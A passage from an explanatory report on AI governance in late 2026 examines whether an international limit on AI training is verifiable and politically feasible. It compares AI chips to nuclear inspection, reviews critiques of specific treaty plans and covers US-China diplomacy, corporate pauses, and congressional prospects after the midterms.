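Inspectors' visits also created opportunities for spying. According to the article in War on the Rocks, this problem may be worse for AI because better monitoring can expose more secrets.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missiles with biological weapons. Missile silos are large, fixed and distinctive, so analysts can count them in satellite images. A fermenter might be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector may also see valuable commercial processes. An AI training cluster is as conspicuous as a silo, but the same chips may serve customers, scientists and the army. An inspector who checks whether a training run stayed under a cap could also learn how quickly the country can gather computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work.

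AI makes this worse because it can find patterns in records that look harmless. Repeated reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a list of failed chips might show how reliable a country's computers are. A government would also have to worry that its rival could learn more from the same records years later, using better AI. If negotiators gave inspectors less information, more doubt would remain, which opponents of the treaty at home could use to demand further checks.

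Raising the chance of detection therefore has a drawback that the formula leaves out, and it might lead a government to refuse a treaty it would have kept. The article proposes that monitoring systems separate evidence of compliance from all other information and let the inspected country check what inspectors collected and kept. Whether this can work against a determined state is still conjecture, according to the article.

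The argument is strongest when permitted and forbidden work run on the same chips. It is weaker against the hardwired pause, because once the old chips were gone, inspectors would have less training to examine that is legal but secret.

The agreement discussed in the article is also milder than any of the caps, since it would only require governments to declare large training runs in advance and let the other side monitor them. Even so, a country that expected its lead to become permanent would have little reason to join, because the advance notice would mostly help its rivals.

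### The nuclear comparison

People who want an AI treaty often cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they can get help with civilian nuclear power. The treaty recognised five countries as already having nuclear weapons and let them keep those weapons, though they promised to negotiate on disarmament.

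Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* cites this record as a reason not to copy the treaty. Four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since, and the article attributes restraint elsewhere mostly to American promises to defend allies.

Nuclear weapons have spread less under the Non-Proliferation Treaty than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine countries have them today, five of which the treaty recognises as nuclear powers. Of the other four, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and Israel probably had a bomb before it existed. South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined in 1991. The clearest failures involved countries that had signed. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, and inspectors missed much of Iraq's secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf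 War.

Alliances probably did much to keep countries from building nuclear weapons, and nobody can neatly separate their effect from the treaty's. But even a well-protected country wants to know that its neighbours aren't building bombs, and inspections can help show that. Free Beacon's argument is more troubling for AI, because it is hard to see how the United States could promise to protect an ally from somebody else's superintelligence.

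Chips are easier to control than uranium in some ways and harder in others.

| | Highly enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | A dozen or so countries have enrichment plants | One company makes nearly all the leading chips |
| Civilian demand | Small, since most power stations use a much weaker grade | Enormous, and for the same chips |
| Amount needed | Roughly 25 kg for a simple bomb, set mostly by physics | Falls as training methods improve |
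| How long it lasts | Practically for ever | Usually a few years |
| What it produces | A bomb that works once | Weights that anyone with access can copy |

The greatest disadvantage is that the computation needed to train a dangerous AI falls over time. An inspector who cannot account for 10 kg of a country's uranium can be fairly relaxed about it for decades, but a stock of chips that is harmless today might be enough for a dangerous training run in five years.

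The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly required countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, while an AI limit must bind the countries leading in AI. In that respect it is more like the American and Soviet missile agreements, some of which relied on both sides accepting rough equality. One extra hidden missile would have gained either side very little, but a small violation of an AI limit could gain a country a great deal if a small lead in AI can become permanent.

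### Friedman's case against Plan A

Friedman agrees that large data centres are fairly easy to observe, but argues that Plan A mistakes a technical achievement for a political one, because monitoring can't make a bargain acceptable to both sides. Plan A would give China access to advanced algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved America's lead as containment. Both governments could fear superintelligence and still fail to agree on any way of dividing the power and the profits.

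He also criticises the plan's assumption that Chinese leaders will want a deal once they understand the danger. They might understand it and still prefer weaker AI of their own to a stronger shared system that exposed their research and reduced the Communist Party's control. An American president can't reorganise the industry alone, because companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would also want something in return for their help.

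Friedman doubts that putting data centres within the other side's reach would deter cheating. He thinks it could tempt a government to seize or destroy them during a false alarm.

Friedman reports that members of Plan A's team give it only a 3 to 15% chance of happening. They also estimate about a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. An unlikely plan can still be the best one available, so these estimates don't refute Plan A as a recommendation. But the scenario is mainly useful for studying how an agreement might work after two governments have decided they want it, and Friedman is right that this decision is the hardest part to explain.

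He would start with smaller steps, such as notices of certain activities, limited access to civilian data centres, shared tests for specific dangers, and crisis hotlines. Each side could reverse its concessions if the other misbehaved. Governments are more likely to accept these steps, but the steps would not stop either country from training a larger model.

### Countries that refuse

A deal between the United States and China would leave nearly 200 other countries free to refuse. Most could do little harm at first, because they can't make advanced chips and the agreement would bind their suppliers. Plan A would also offer smaller countries a share of the chips for joining. Plan A says worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy". Friedman says this ignores a whole new set of political conflicts.

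Some proposals would use trade to put pressure on other countries. A bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop the construction of new AI computing capacity in the United States and restrict related exports. Others would allow the use of force. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and the MIRI draft allows sabotage or military action when milder measures are not enough.

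A small country might believe a threat of force, but the threat would be much less credible against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. Force might therefore help make smaller countries comply, but it couldn't bring either of the two leading countries into the agreement.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

President Trump has rejected limits outright. On 19 November 2026 he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He also called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). In September he had said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). Garekar explains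 in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) that he sees AI as a contest with China that the United States has to win. He mainly objects to holding back, and that objection would apply even if inspectors could detect every violation.

Trump has preferred a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed in September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies, notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, but say they "will" do only one thing, which is meet regularly to set standards. A company that ignored the accord would break no law, so L in the formula would be little more than embarrassment.

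Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May to start an official dialogue on AI, and in September to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to also share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the presidents met again in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi said AI must remain under human control. But three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)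 reports that two Chinese ministries objected.

None of these agreements limits training. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding agreements with real enforcement are probably impossible right now. He proposes instead that each country make its own AI safer out of self-interest and explain to the other what it is doing. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he thinks Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it.

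MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also advise against aiming for a treaty, or even shared norms. Their model is the 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader made his policy conditional on the other's. Such a promise needs little verification because each side would keep it anyway, but for the same reason it can't stop a government from doing what it wants. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official whom they criticise, would use the talks to seek some limits on China's AI and modest ones on America's.

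### What the companies have done

In some respects companies have held back more than governments have asked them to. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write in *People must remain in control of the future* that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". They complain that they had to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

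Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. In The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, Amodei calls this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows that a company can stop for a few weeks without a law requiring it. But if the companies are that close, one that stopped alone for a year would probably lose its place, so the delay is weak evidence that voluntary restraint could last.

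In a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", more than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development. This is a more modest request than an immediate pause.

Altman and Brockman go further and propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which would rise as safety methods improved. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman also don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke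 the rules.

### Voters and the new Congress

Polls suggest that many Americans would accept some kind of limit. Wiblin cites figures that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. Four in five, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But people can want safety rules without wanting a compute cap, and the pollsters didn't mention a cap's drawbacks.

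AI also mattered somewhat in November's elections. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* cites an NBC exit poll in which 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local races.

Voters approved bans or restrictions on data centres in at least 38 jurisdictions, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* gives reasons not to overstate these results. Twenty-one of the successful measures were in Ohio, and some only changed zoning or approval rules. Companies can also build elsewhere, and Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. Even so, Hashim reports a Goldman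 Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data centre capacity.

A national moratorium like the one in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would prevent companies from avoiding it by moving to another state, but they could still train larger models in the data centres they already have. One investment officer quoted in The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026) expects Trump to veto any such bill immediately.

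Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Even if they all vote together, they will need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, but that overriding a veto would be pretty hard at today's level of concern about AI.

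Democrats don't all want the same bill either. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence to top the agenda on the first day. Others prefer safety standards or making developers liable for harm. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that hearings and demands for documents will come first, and that bipartisan measures such as chip export controls are the most likely to pass. Hashim is more hopeful and predicts that a bill regulating frontier models will pass in early 2027, perhaps with Trump's signature. Wiblin expects Congress to override Trump only after another shock at least as serious as the Hugging Face attack.

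A large enough majority in Congress could restrict American companies and exports, but only the president can negotiate an agreement with China. Unless Trump changes his mind, an international limit will probably have to wait until his term ends in January 2029.

### Who calls limits infeasible?

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. Only the first bears on feasibility, and it assumes that authoritarian states would keep developing AI. They probably would if American companies paused alone, but a verified treaty would be designed to stop them too. His objection to a joint pause therefore depends on whether China would accept and keep such a treaty,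 which his three reasons don't address.

Amodei wants the government to have the power to halt models that are too dangerous, so he doesn't think every compulsory stop is infeasible. He also says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible.

Among other critics, Sheehan doubts binding agreements at present, and he says the approach may have to change if the technology does. Friedman objects to an immediate grand bargain but supports a gradual one. Free Beacon's article makes the broadest claim, that no treaty would work and that it is already too late. Its evidence is that Chinese hackers have used a hacking program built on an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone can recall such models, but it is weak evidence about whether governments could prevent much larger ones.

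Many people reject the claim that a halt is impossible. The MIRI agreement and the Berkeley professors' hardwired pause both include ways to enforce one. Sanders, explaining the ban he and Casar have proposed, says that someone racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, which implies that they think it is possible not to build it.

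Some critics also blame the companies for making limits less feasible. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told readers to judge Anthropic by its actions, Common Dreams reported. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft that would override some state AI laws and restrict the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei says he will now make passing his proposals one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong safety laws, and says it could easily prove him wrong by publicly supporting a bill that does what the essay describes.
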